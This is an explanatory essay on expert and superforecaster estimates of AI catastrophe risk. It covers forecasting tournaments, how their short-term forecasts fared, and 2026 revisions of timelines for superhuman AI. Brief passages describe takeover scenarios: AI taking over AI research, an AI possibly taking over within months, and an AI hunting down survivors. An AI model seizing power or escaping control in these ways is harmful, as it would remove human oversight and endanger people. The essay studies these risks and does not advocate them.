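Experts can also forecast the danger from AI directly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams to exchange arguments, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

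No one could score forecasts for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Superforecasters did better at this, but mainly because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they know how their own group thinks.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts.

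Experts' estimates were about eight times as high for extinction and nearly six times as high for catastrophe. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether AI would cause a huge disaster, and much less about whether anyone would survive one.

These figures don't represent expert opinion in general. The extinction estimate came from 29 AI experts. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Small probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. The institute had not tested whether the same happens with experts or superforecasters.

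### How little argument changed

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, though they could still be right.

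The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Several people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger.

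The two groups understood each other's arguments well and agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. Sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group at 40 percent. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the typical worried participant said 2045 and the typical sceptic said 2450.

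### How far sceptics relied on past survival

Sceptics in the 2022 tournament cited humanity's record as one of several arguments. One team pointed to people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions", and another mentioned the base rate, meaning how often such disasters have happened before. A base rate for extinction, like an estimate from Laplace's rule of succession, depends heavily on which cases are counted.

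Sceptics put more weight on how hard it would be to kill everyone. They pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, including tribes with no outside contact, and that AI would have little reason to hunt them down. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and armies to fight back. This is a better argument than noting that humanity has survived so far, because it identifies specific obstacles to extinction. But it is mostly about whether the last few thousand people would survive, and gives little reason to think that everyone else would.

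Both groups in the 2023 project reasoned from history but chose different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups had expected much slower progress. The table, from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

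| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so the results are not independent. If they count as one surprise, the experts' view of AI progress is only two to four times better supported than the superforecasters'. Multiplying the results together as if they were independent would raise that to about 65 times. Participants made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the errors reflect what people could have known then.

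The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This partly supports the expectation that the future will resemble the past, although many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen. For AI, the two formulas produce opposite predictions because AI was already improving rapidly.

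The institute found almost no relationship between how accurately people forecast these questions and how worried they were about long-term danger. The next big group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9 percent.

More recent forecasts mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

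### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it as *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this to happen, but that it was more likely than not to happen later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at first running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent.

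In August 2026 the group reported that its forecasts had barely changed, but three months later it revised them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. In the update, the contributors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

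Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI's contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 percent. Several simpler calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the calculations share some evidence, much of it from one company.

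The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November story in Nextgov/FCW and Defense One. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano had expected ordinary trial and error to teach people much about alignment, but he warned that AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz notes that many people remained sceptical. A forecast that moves by more than a year in three months could easily move back, but over several years forecasters had mostly erred by expecting too little.

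### What follows from being wrong about speed

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when advanced AI will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it will be. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 20 percent chance that it would arrive this century and a 1 percent chance that it would cause extinction if it did. The overall risk would be 0.2 percent. Learning that advanced AI was certain to arrive this century would raise the overall risk to 1 percent, but would not show that their original 1 percent estimate was too low.

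Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 had been 0.225 percent. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, their median rose to 1 percent. Among the experts who answered, the median rose from 2 to 6 percent. Correcting the superforecasters' views on timing therefore closes only part of their gap with the experts. By contrast, British officials before the Second World War were right that bombers would improve but predicted about ten times too many deaths.

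But the chance of surviving advanced AI may depend on how soon it comes. In 2022, arrival "by 2070" could have meant up to 48 years to prepare, whereas arrival in 2028 would leave six. Some of the sceptics' reasons for confidence depend on researchers having time to develop safety methods and governments having time to pass and enforce laws. The tournament's follow-up question did not ask about the risk if AI arrived within six years, so nobody knows how much higher the sceptics' answers would have been.

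Two of the sceptics' arguments still hold if AI arrives earlier than they expected. Remote islands are just as hard to reach whether it arrives in 2028 or 2070, and AI could still transform research quickly but the rest of society slowly, as electricity transformed factories only after decades of rebuilding. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century, but thought it would take centuries to displace humans. The new forecasts cast more doubt on that second assumption, because AI that speeds up its own development could also shorten the time between becoming capable and becoming powerful.
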